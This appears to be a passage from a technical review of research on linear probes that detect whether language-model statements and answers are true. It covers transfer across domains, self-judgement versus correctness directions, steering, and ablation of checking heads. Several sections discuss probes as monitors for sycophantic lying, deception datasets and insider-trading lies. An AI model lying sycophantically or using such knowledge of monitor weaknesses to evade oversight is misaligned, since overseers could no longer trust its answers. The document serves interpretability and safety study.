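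The balance also seems to depend on the model. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. They counted as successful if their AUROC was above 0.5, which is a very low bar. The models differ in age and training as well as size. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B also came from layer 12 or 13, around where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong, so probes from a deeper layer might have succeeded on more topics. Still, Marks and Tegmark found a similar pattern with "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. True and false statements separated in opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but along a common direction in LLaMA-2-70B. The failures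 on negation in small, early models are therefore weak evidence about what a current model represents.

More varied training data help too. According to Ying and colleagues, Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on other tasks, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred robustly. This is probably for the same reason that negated statements help: a cue that goes along with truth in one dataset often fails or reverses in another, so relying on it does little to improve a probe's accuracy across many datasets. A checker trained only on mathematics could still learn to rely on cues that fail in other domains.

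### Statements the model can't judge

The probes described so far classify statements only as true or false, but a model may have no information about a statement. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, and added statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Two-way probes often classified the statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. Probes trained on all three categories could tell them apart, and the best of these also transferred between subjects better than the two-way probes.

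The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two-way probes, which were not trained on invented statements and could output "neither" only when they were uncertain. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" were not opposites, and they conclude that models do not store truth and falsehood on a single axis. The result may be partly due to the training set-up, in which each probe had to reject invented statements as well as statements of the opposite truth value. A probe might also recognise invented statements by their unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that such statements need further validation as stand-ins for real gaps in a model's knowledge.

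But a checker also needs the third verdict, "can't tell". A checker that has never encountered the statute in the limitation argument should return that verdict when asked whether the period is six years or ten, and a two-way probe can only return true or false.

### When the truth takes several steps to work out

Poulis and colleagues built a series of tasks in which deciding whether a statement is true takes progressively more work. Recalling where Paris is, for example, takes one step. The factual tasks all rely on knowing the locations of cities, so the added difficulty doesn't come from more obscure facts.

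| Task | What the model has to do | Example, slightly shortened |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | Paris is in France |
| F1 | Recall one fact and apply "not" | Paris is not in Australia |
| F2 | Recall two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| F3 | Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund |
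| F5 | Make two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany and 1 in Greece: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Berlin, Boston |
| A1 | Do one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | Do two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | Do three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate probe for each task at every layer. For F0 to F3, the probes were almost perfect by the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and counting over longer lists, they peaked in much later layers, presumably because the model has to compute a result before it can compare it with the stated one. F3 behaves like F2 because the model can answer it by recalling two facts, without counting.

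The probes also got worse as the number of steps grew. At layer 25, a probe trained on F3 reached an AUROC of 0.57 on F4, while one trained on F4 reached 0.82. Performance dropped as soon as the list contained three cities. In arithmetic, a probe trained on one operation did much worse on two and worse still on three, and one trained on two scored below 0.65 on three.

The probe trained on one-step arithmetic averaged 0.96 on F0 to F2, which are about geography. In this experiment, moving from arithmetic to geography reduced performance much less than adding steps within either subject. This gives some hope that a mathematics checker will work in other subjects, but only for claims the model can settle in a step or two.

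The decline has several possible causes. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that the statements get longer as they get harder, and the probe reads only the final token. They also did not check whether the models could solve the tasks. If a model hasn't worked out a three-step sum by the full stop, it has no judgment of the statement's truth for a probe to detect. A checker that writes out its reasoning can do the sum one step at a time, so these results don't show that it would fail. The largest of the four models had 9 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

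The wording around a statement also affects the truth direction a probe finds and how well the probe transfers. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. In the early and middle layers, the resulting truth directions had little similarity to those from the bare statements, though different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. With instructions, the one-step arithmetic probe improved from 0.96 to 1.0 on the simple geography tasks, and the two-step probe, which had transferred only weakly without them, reached 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting tasks remained poor.

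In a control that kept the question but dropped "Answer:" from the end, the directions stayed close to those from the bare statements, so the question alone was not enough to cause the change. A second control kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with unrelated words, which shifted the directions somewhat but did not produce the same improvement in transfer. A model seems to represent correctness in a more widely usable form when the prompt both asks for a judgment and leaves a place to give it. Studies that only show statements to a model may therefore underestimate how well it could judge them.

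### Five types of truth and two types of lying

The truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, the graded-mix view above, is based on a broader set of tests. Ying and colleagues trained a separate probe in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on each of five types of truth: definitional truths ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical facts, logical truths, facts within fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"), and ethical judgments about whether an action is wrong. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own type, and all five transferred well to the others. The definitional probe, for example, reached 0.99 on empirical facts.

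The same probes reached only about 0.55 on two datasets of lies. One contained the sycophantic lying described earlier, in which a model abandons its answer to agree with a supposed expert. The other contained expectation-inverted lying, in which the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues counted a true statement as a lie in this setting because the user had asked for false ones.

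With that labelling, a probe that tracked literal truth would rank the inverted cases backwards and score near 0, while one that tracked whether the model was doing as asked would score near 1. A score of 0.55 fits neither. When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on the inverted cases and tested it on the five truth types, it scored about 0.28, meaning its ranking was partly reversed.

The joint probe described earlier, whose training data included both kinds of lying, did about as well on each dataset as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that domain-general truth directions exist. But to work on the inverted cases, a direction has to rank false statements above true ones, so the joint probe can't be measuring objective correctness across all these datasets. It measures something closer to honesty, in the sense of giving the answer that the situation calls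 for, so a developer who wants to know whether a medical claim is right needs a different tool.

Part of the gap between sycophancy and the other types comes from post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on the non-ethical truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. These probes were more strongly regularized, with a heavier penalty on large weights, which may be why the figures are a little above 0.55. Qwen models showed the same drop only with this heavier penalty. If the pattern holds more widely, a probe that works on a base model could become less reliable after post-training.

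### When two truth directions count as the same

Some researchers, including Azizian and colleagues, have argued that truth is encoded separately for each task because probes trained on different tasks have weights that are nearly at right angles. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 at right angles and −1 for opposites. Ying and colleagues think it is the wrong measure. Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 numbers in each activation vector, but nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 200 directions. Two probes can differ widely along the remaining directions and still give the same verdicts. They propose the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

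cos_Σ(*w*_A, *w*_B) = *w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_B / (√(*w*_Aᵀ Σ *w*_A) √(*w*_Bᵀ Σ *w*_B)),

where *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. Directions along which the data hardly vary then count for very little.

In an invented example, the data vary along two directions, with a variance of 1 along the first and 0.01 along the second. One probe has weights (1, 3) and the other has weights (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, because the second direction hardly affects either probe's scores.

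Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in the AUROC of transferred probes (*R*² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity accounted for 56%. Cosine similarity was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred very well, so nearly perpendicular probes are poor evidence for separate notions of truth.

The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks because the measure's formula is the same as the one for the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, any probe whose scores closely match its scores will also do well. Calculating the measure also requires labelled examples from the new domain to train that second probe. A developer without legal labels therefore can't use it to predict whether a probe will work in law, although it can explain why a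 probe transferred.

### Removing and adding truth directions

If every type of truth depended on the same direction, removing what predicts one type should ruin the probes for the others. Ying and colleagues tested this with LEACE, which changes the activations so that no linear probe can predict a chosen label from them. They erased one truth type at a time and retrained the probes. Performance on the erased type fell to chance, as expected, but probes for the other types still worked almost perfectly on their own data. When tested on other domains, these probes transferred to some and failed completely on others, depending on which type had been erased. A model fitted to these results gave the most weight to groups of directions that three to six domains share.

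In a second experiment, they trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process on what was left. The first five directions worked well across domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset in which models lie about insider trading. After removing these directions and others shared by smaller groups of domains, they trained probes on single domains. These probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance elsewhere.

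The other probes still worked after erasure, so a single truth direction can't explain the results. Strictly separate directions can't explain them either, because five successive directions worked nearly everywhere. Each joint direction could still be a sum of specific ones.

Steering gives some support to that possibility. Ying and colleagues tested the smaller Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions, each with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. For each question, they measured log *P*(correct) − log *P*(wrong) before and after adding a truth direction to the model's activations. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If the logarithms are natural, the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5% and fell by about 7%, respectively.

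These effects were small, and close to zero when the model initially favored the wrong answer. Steering mostly made the model more confident in answers it already had right. The general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised the wrong one more. Ying and colleagues suggest that general directions may be useful for monitoring a model but not for changing its behavior. However, the test used only factual questions, which favors directions trained on facts, and the direction for sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

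Ying and colleagues also caution that a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the statements for four of the five truth types, so the statements may contain surface cues that people missed when filtering them. The experiments cover only linear probes, and other types of truth may behave differently. They warn that even a probe trained on many kinds of deception may miss a new one.

### From statements to arguments

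In the six-year version of the limitation argument, every premise can be true while the conclusion is false. The model can't recall whether this invented client sued in time, so it has to work out the answer from the dates. The studies above mostly test recall, the knowledge part of checking, and provide much less evidence about the procedure for finding errors. Even the logical statements used by Ying and colleagues include textbook facts, such as "99 < 100" and the definition of a contrapositive, which a model can recognise without following an argument. Marks and Tegmark deliberately limited their study to simple, uncontroversial facts and treated the correctness of answers to questions as a separate notion. The multi-step tasks of Poulis and colleagues come closest to checking an argument, and the probes' performance deteriorated quickly on them.

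Many of the false statements are also much easier to reject than the errors a checker meets in practice. One of Azaria and Mitchell's was "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". Servedio and colleagues replaced such statements with false ones that were about as plausible to the model as the truth. At layer 16 of Llama-2-7B, probes trained on the original statements classified about 74% of the new ones correctly. The researchers then took trivia questions that the model answered correctly in about five of ten attempts, and trained and tested probes on its answers. Average accuracy at the best layer was only 59%. Such questions make the test hard, but they are also the ones on which a checker would be most useful.

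Bao and colleagues got more encouraging results with a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. On exam questions from 57 subjects, their probes trained only on simple statements ranked right answers above wrong ones better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. They also used a probe to filter the model's answers to trivia questions. The model was right on 55.3% of all its answers and on 64.1% of those the probe accepted, which made up 80.3% of the total. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

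With long answers, it is also unclear where to apply the probe. A short statement has an obvious end point, but an error in a legal opinion could be anywhere. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad applied two-way probes to every token of a statement, performance fell substantially. The probes confidently classified even words such as "the" and "city" as true or false, before the sentence contained a claim.

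## Probes that predict whether a model's own answer is right

A dataset of statements contains the same true and false sentences for every model, but when a probe predicts whether a model's own answer is right, the false examples are that model's mistakes. A model usually gives an answer because it assigns the answer a high probability, so its mistakes are rarely as implausible as the sentence "Zebras can fly."

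In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had trouble recognizing its own wrong answers to trivia questions. When it judged its answers, it accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. On a subset of 1,929 questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. When the researchers supplied wrong answers to questions in this subset, it accepted 31% of the plausible ones, 11% of those that were on topic but clearly wrong, and 2% of those that belonged to a different question. Part of this gap arises because the model's own mistakes fall only on questions it got wrong, while the supplied answers also covered many questions it could answer.

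A probe can also predict success from the difficulty of the question, without assessing the answer. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct's activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. These probes reached an AUROC of 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on mathematics, compared with 0.85 and 0.92 for probes at the answer itself. The question probes therefore achieved more than half of the answer probes' margin over chance.

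A question's difficulty can't help a probe choose between two answers to that question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe at the answer to choose one. Accuracy rose on all three datasets. On some groups of questions the gain was 30 to 40 points, mostly where the model had shown no preference for the right answer. The probe must therefore detect something about the answer as well as the question, at least on the dataset it was trained on.

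### Transfer that output probabilities can match

To test transfer, Orgad and colleagues used ten datasets, including trivia, film roles, pronoun resolution, inference between sentences, mathematics and the sentiment of film reviews. For each dataset, they found the layer and token where a probe trained on it worked best. They then trained probes on the other datasets at that layer and token, and tested them on the original dataset. This helped the transferred probes somewhat, because choosing the layer and token required labelled answers from the test dataset.

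Orgad and colleagues count a reversed ranking as transfer, so no score could fall below 0.5. A probe with no information might score 0.47 on one sample and 0.53 on another, and both would count as 0.53. Most of the scores were above 0.5, but those only slightly above it are no evidence of transfer.

Orgad and colleagues then compared the probes with a baseline that needs no training. The baseline scores an answer by the lowest logit among its tokens, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. An answer therefore gets a low score if the model was unsure of any part of it. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this baseline had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.71 on mathematics, but only 0.53 on Winobias, a test of pronoun resolution. Probes transferred to a new task rarely beat it. The main exceptions were transfers between tasks that both required recalling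 facts or both required common sense. Probes also transferred better from trivia to mathematics than in the other direction, which the researchers could not explain.

They base their skill-specific view on these results and add that earlier studies may have overstated how well probes generalize. If the logits are available and do as well, a developer has no reason to use a probe trained on another task. The comparison with logits is weaker evidence about what the model represents, because two signals can have the same AUROC and make different mistakes. Subtracting one score from the other therefore doesn't show that the probe relied on the model's output probabilities. Showing that would require testing whether the probe still predicts correctness among answers with equal logits.

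The logit baseline is also some evidence that part of the signal for correctness is general. Low confidence in a token is associated with error in both trivia and mathematics, even though no one trained the logits to show this. The signal is crude and almost disappears on Winobias.

### Clusters of related tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric reason why probes fail to transfer. They used seven datasets: three of general-knowledge questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology questions, and two of arithmetic and mathematical word problems. A language model labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. In the main experiment, the linear probes took as input the last-layer activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the token that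 ends the answer. Other layers and two other models gave similar results.

Probes transferred among the three general-knowledge datasets, but not to or from biology and mathematics. The probes' directions followed the same pattern. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a cosine similarity above 0.7, but most pairs were below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call those pairs near-orthogonal, which is a loose use of the term because a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer. A correlation of this size doesn't establish Azizian and colleagues' claim that the geometry caused the failures. They also used ordinary cosine similarity, which Ying and colleagues found misleading for statements.

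Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, which set most of their weights to zero. For most pairs of tasks, the probes shared less than 15% of their non-zero weights, compared with more than 30% for the general-knowledge pairs that transferred. This evidence is at best suggestive, because when several activations carry the same information, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest. Two probes could therefore read the same signal from different activations.

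In a two-dimensional map of the activations, most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was much smaller than the difference between tasks. The tasks could still share a truth direction, with right answers displaced from wrong ones in the same direction within every cluster. An AUROC calculated within one task doesn't depend on where that task's cluster lies.

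Their most important test left out one dataset at a time. For every dataset, a probe trained on the other six did substantially worse than one trained on that dataset. A more flexible probe, with 16 small neural networks and a component that learned which to use for each answer, was no better than a linear one. It still fell short when the researchers gave it an advantage by choosing its settings on the test task.

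They then tried to build a good probe for the seventh dataset by combining the six existing ones,

*w* = α₁*w*₁ + α₂*w*₂ + … + α₆*w*₆,

and chose the weights α with labelled answers from the seventh dataset. This also did worse than a probe trained on that dataset from scratch. Azizian and colleagues conclude that the direction they needed lay outside anything the other six could produce.

The practical problem is clearest when setting a safe threshold. The goal was for a probe to accept at most 30% of the wrong answers in an unfamiliar task. With its default threshold, a probe trained on the other tasks accepted 34% on average, but in the worst fifth of cases it accepted 69% or more. Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits the error rate. A version designed for several tasks reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the right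 answers, down from 52%.

### What joint training can show

Azizian and colleagues also trained a single probe on all seven datasets, and it did almost as well on each as a probe trained only on that dataset. Ying and colleagues got a similar result with statements and took it as proof of a domain-general truth direction, while Azizian and colleagues take theirs as further evidence of separate directions. Joint training can't settle which interpretation is right, as an invented example shows.

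Let *e*₁, *e*₂ and *e*₃ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. Suppose right answers have the activation *e*₁ in law, *e*₂ in medicine and *e*₃ in history, and wrong answers have the negative of the vector for their subject. The probe *w* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ gives every right answer in law and medicine a score of 1 and every wrong answer a score of −1, so its AUROC is 1 in both subjects, even though their activations are perpendicular. In history it gives every answer a score of 0, so its AUROC is 0.5.

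Now suppose there is also a shared truth direction, *e*₀. Right answers have the activation *e*₀ + 2*e*₁ in law, *e*₀ + 2*e*₂ in medicine and *e*₀ + 2*e*₃ in history, and wrong answers have the negatives of these. A probe trained on law and medicine together is again perfect in both, but it also works in history, because the shared direction contributes to every score. Since the probe is perfect on its training subjects in both examples, only testing on a subject left out of training distinguishes them.

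Azizian and colleagues found that their joint probe performed about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes. They argue that overlapping directions would have interfered with each other, so the sum would have done badly. But directions that partly agree reinforce each other when added, as *e*₀ does here, so the result fits both examples.

Their leave-one-out test is more informative, although its standard of success is too strict to rule out a shared direction. Suppose the second example has seven subjects instead of three, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 2 along every direction. The AUROC of the best linear probe in history is then:

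- 0.94 if it is trained on history
- 0.71 if it is trained on the six other subjects
- 0.62 if it is trained on one other subject

No weighting of the six other probes can exceed 0.71, and any two single-subject probes have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. This example therefore reproduces most of what Azizian and colleagues found, even though it was built with a shared truth direction. Their results are strong evidence against a single direction that accounts for all of the probes' performance, but they are compatible with a weak shared direction alongside stronger subject-specific ones, as in the graded-mix view.

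Even so, this result contrasts sharply with that of Bürger and colleagues, where a general direction passed the same kind of test almost perfectly. Their statements covered different subjects, but all required the model to recall a simple fact. The datasets of Azizian and colleagues also differ in what the model has to do, and the model itself produced the wrong answers in them.

### Answers within a chain of reasoning

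Both studies used models that answer fairly directly. Reasoning models write long chains of thought, in which they often reach an answer and then try another approach. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split these chains wherever the model changed approach, which it often marked with a word such as "wait" or "alternatively". Another model extracted the answer from each part and checked it against the known correct answer. A small probe used the reasoning model's activations at the end of each part to predict whether that part's answer was correct.

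The table gives the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model. GSM8K contains school mathematics, MATH and AIME contain competition problems, and KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic puzzles. A probe trained and tested on AIME reached 0.80.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
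| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their probes transfer within mathematics but not reliably between mathematics and logic. However, the logic probe ranked mathematical answers better than it ranked answers to logic puzzles, and on AIME it did as well as a probe trained on AIME. Its probabilities were much less reliable. On MATH, they differed from the actual rate of correct answers by 0.19 on average, compared with 0.03 for the probe trained on MATH. A developer could use the logic probe to rank mathematical answers but would need some labelled examples to choose a threshold.

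The rankings support only limited conclusions. All four datasets have short answers that a program can check, and Zhang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline from output probabilities. The probe may also partly measure problem difficulty, because a chain of thought on an easy problem contains mostly right answers. In a separate test on MATH, a probe that read the activations a tenth of the way through a part of the chain was about 65% accurate, compared with 79% at the end. The answer did not yet exist at the earlier point, so the probe was predicting whether the model would succeed.

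Reasoning training may strengthen the signal. On MATH, a probe of the ordinary chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse than one of the reasoning model, even when both probes predicted only whether the final answer was right. If this holds for other models, the results of Orgad et al. and Azizian et al. may understate how well probes would work on current reasoning models. But better performance within mathematics doesn't imply better transfer to other domains.

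### Predicting the verdict or the truth

The asymmetric transfer reported in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* involved probes that predicted whether Gemma would accept its own answer, not whether the answer was right. The probes read the activations at the line break after the answer, before the model received the instruction to check it. The two tasks were TriviaQA and MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The MNLI results cover only the "neither" cases, because the model almost never changed its answer on the others.

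On its own task, the TriviaQA probe reached an AUROC of 0.986 and the MNLI probe 0.868. The MNLI probe did even better on TriviaQA than on its own task, while the TriviaQA probe was only a little above chance on MNLI. The researchers suggest that the MNLI probe relies on a general evaluative feature and the TriviaQA probe on one too specific to trivia, possibly because trivia offers more shortcuts. For example, the fame of the person in the answer may help predict whether the model will accept it, but fame is irrelevant to judging the relation between two sentences.

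Other probes in the same study predicted whether the second answer the model gave, after checking its first, was right. They reached 0.891 on TriviaQA and 0.697 on MNLI, but only 0.560 and 0.549 when trained on one task and tested on the other. So one probe trained on MNLI activations could predict the model's verdicts on trivia, while another could barely predict whether its second answers were right. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the second probe was also weaker on MNLI itself, but it raises the possibility that the probes that transfer are detecting the model's opinion of its answer rather than whether the answer is right.

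### When the model's opinion is wrong

Lu tested this possibility on 5,549 mathematics problems with numerical answers and 17,856 questions about which actor played a role in a film. Four models, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, answered each question eight times. For each question that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, Lu chose one right and one wrong answer at random. Right and wrong answers therefore came from the same questions, so a probe could not separate them by detecting which questions were hard.

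In a separate prompt, the model then said whether it believed each answer was correct. Lu kept a pair only if the model was confident about both answers, meaning that its probability of "yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3. The activations came from the last token of the answer, before the model saw this prompt. Each answer belongs to one of four cells:

| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
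|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C | D |

Let *μ*_A be the average activation in cell A, and likewise for the other cells. Lu defines one direction for self-judgement and one for correctness:

*W*_self = ½[(*μ*_A − *μ*_B) + (*μ*_C − *μ*_D)]

*W*_correct = ½[(*μ*_A − *μ*_C) + (*μ*_B − *μ*_D)]

The first direction is the average of two differences between endorsed and rejected answers, one taken among right answers and the other among wrong ones. The second is the average difference between right and wrong answers, taken separately among endorsed and rejected ones. Their sum is *μ*_A − *μ*_D, the difference between right answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects. Most answers in ordinary data belong to one of these two groups, so an ordinary correctness probe will tend to mix both directions.

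A simple model shows which of them wins when they conflict. Suppose correctness shifts the activation by *a* for a right answer and −*a* for a wrong one, and self-judgement shifts it by *b* for an endorsed answer and −*b* for a rejected one. The mixed direction is then 2*a* + 2*b*, and the average activation in cell C differs from that in cell B by 2*b* − 2*a*. The score of C exceeds the score of B by

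(2*a* + 2*b*) · (2*b* − 2*a*) = 4(|*b*|² − |*a*|²).

If self-judgement affects the activations more than correctness does, the mixed probe ranks wrong answers that the model judges correct above correct answers that it judges wrong. Lu's full model also includes an interaction between correctness and self-judgement, which cancels out of both directions.

In cells B and C, the model's self-judgement conflicts with whether its answer is right. Lu first tested a plain difference of means between right and wrong answers, fitted without any information about self-judgement. When trained on one domain and tested on the other, this probe ranked C above B in all eight combinations of model and transfer direction, with AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.874, so its scores tracked the model's self-judgement rather than correctness.

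The table below gives the results for the two separate directions on the conflict cases, averaged over the middle and later layers. A score above 0.5 means that endorsed answers ranked higher for *W*_self and that right answers ranked higher for *W*_correct.

| Model | *W*_self, mathematics to films | *W*_self, films to mathematics | *W*_correct, mathematics to films | *W*_correct, films to mathematics |
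|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.670 | 0.300 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.572 | 0.222 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.781 | 0.286 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.776 | 0.167 | 0.441 |

Only the self-judgement direction transferred, and it did so every time. The same happened on exam questions from MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. There, Lu inserted each possible answer instead of letting the model write one. Across 16 combinations, *W*_self scored between 0.544 and 0.823 and *W*_correct between 0.206 and 0.487.

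Lu checked several other explanations. The gap between the two directions remained after adjusting for the probability and length of the answers, and in samples where B and C had similar lengths. Random directions and shuffled labels did not reproduce it. On MMLU and TruthfulQA, Lu also replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters X and Y and swapped their meanings, in case the direction encoded a tendency to agree. *W*_self still scored higher in all 16 combinations, though four of the differences were too uncertain to count as evidence because those tests had very few rejected right answers. In one combination, the gap disappeared after adjusting for answer probability and for which letter the answer was.

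### How far the result reaches

*W*_correct also usually failed within its training domain. When Lu trained and tested it on different questions from the same domain, it scored above 0.5 in only one of eight cases, Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, where it reached 0.693. The other seven scores were between 0.219 and 0.483. The table therefore doesn't show that models represent correctness in a form that fails to transfer, because in most cases there was no working correctness direction to transfer.

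Scores far below 0.5 can arise when the directions for correctness and self-judgement overlap, even if the model doesn't represent correctness backwards. In an invented example with two coordinates, suppose correctness shifts the activation by ±*a*, where *a* = (1, 0.5), and self-judgement shifts it by ±*b*, where *b* = (3, 0). Right answers that the model rejects are then at *a* − *b* = (−2, 0.5), and wrong answers that it endorses are at (2, −0.5). *W*_correct points along (1, 0.5), so it scores them in proportion to −1.75 and 1.75, which is the wrong order. But the second coordinate alone ranks them correctly. A probe trained to use correctness and ignore self-judgement could find that coordinate, but a difference of averages doesn't. Lu acknowledges that the study did not test nonlinear probes or ones adapted to a task.

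Lu also found a small correctness signal after transfer in a regression on all four cells. The regression compared answers to the same question and estimated how much each direction's score depended on correctness and how much on self-judgement. Right answers scored higher on both directions even with self-judgement held constant, but for *W*_correct the effect of self-judgement was about two to four times as large as that of correctness. Some of the apparent correctness signal could still be self-judgement, because the analysis treats a model that is 71% sure of an answer the same as one that is 99% sure.

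The sample also deliberately excludes every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, and every pair with a hesitant judgement. Only 362 pairs remained from OLMo-3-7B's answers to 5,549 mathematics problems. Within the sample, the models often misjudged their own answers. Llama-3.1-8B rejected about two-thirds of its right answers about films, and Qwen2.5-7B endorsed about three-quarters of its wrong answers in mathematics. The study therefore doesn't show how often correctness and self-judgement conflict in ordinary use. Its results also don't cover models larger than 14 billion parameters. Self-judgement could reflect familiarity, fluency or a habit of saying yes.

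Even with these limits, the result changes what a good transfer score can prove. Imagine a probe that merely reproduces the model's yes-or-no verdicts. If the model accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the probe's AUROC is

½(1 + *t* − *f*).

This probe contains only the model's opinion, yet it scores 0.90 in a subject where the model accepts 95% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones. On trivia, Gemma accepts 98% of right answers and 68% of wrong ones, and at those rates the probe scores 0.65. It would therefore appear to transfer very well to subjects the model knows well, and poorly to those where an independent check is most needed.

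A fair test of whether a probe tracks truth therefore has to ask the model for its opinion in the new subject and measure how much the probe adds to it. Orgad and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct whether its answers were true, and its replies had an AUROC of 0.60 on mathematics and 0.40 on Winobias. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.92 on both. The pure endorsement view is therefore wrong about probes in their own domain, because these probes had learned something about correctness that the model's stated opinion did not contain. The closest evidence of such an advantage in transfer between domains is the small correctness effect in Lu's regression.

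## Interventions on the components that do the checking

A probe can find a signal that the model doesn't use, because information about whether an answer is right may reach parts of the network that don't influence the verdict. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* found that Gemma's verdict on its own answer can be predicted from the activations at the line break after the answer, and also from those at later tokens. But only interventions at the line break affected the verdict.

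Ablation switches a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, to test whether the model needs it. Patching replaces a component's activations with those recorded on a different input. Like steering, it tests whether changing the activations is enough to change what the model does.

### Three attention heads in a number puzzle

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, only on Countdown. In this game, the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, such as 28 from 20, 14 and 40. The model learned to write out one attempt after another in a fixed pattern, marking each with a verdict such as "(not 28)" or "(this works)". This made the checking easy to locate, so Lee and colleagues could study the model's activations just before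 each verdict.

A linear probe on these activations predicted whether the attempt had reached the target, usually with over 90% accuracy after the first few layers. The researchers then searched for weights that push the activations in the probe's direction. Each layer's gated linear unit adds fixed vectors to the activations in amounts that depend on the input. Some of the vectors closest to the probe's direction made words such as "success" and "correct" more likely, and others did the same for "failed" or its Chinese equivalents. Switching off the "success" vectors made the model less certain after a correct attempt, but "this" remained its most likely next word.

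Attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, mattered more. When the model had reached the target, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least 10% of their attention to the target number in the question. Lee and colleagues switched off these heads on 300 problems that the model had previously solved and recognized as solved. The model still found the right combination but nearly always marked it as wrong and kept searching. Switching off just three heads, all in layer 17, had the same effect. It also sharply reduced the activity of most of the "success" vectors, which suggests that the heads detect a match and the vectors help the model mark the answer as correct.

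All 300 problems were ones the model had solved, so an intervention that made it write "not" after every attempt would have scored just as well. The three heads are also only part of the mechanism, since other ways of choosing heads gave different sets that disabled checking. Most of those sets had 8 to 17 heads, but one head from layer 17 appears in every set the paper lists.

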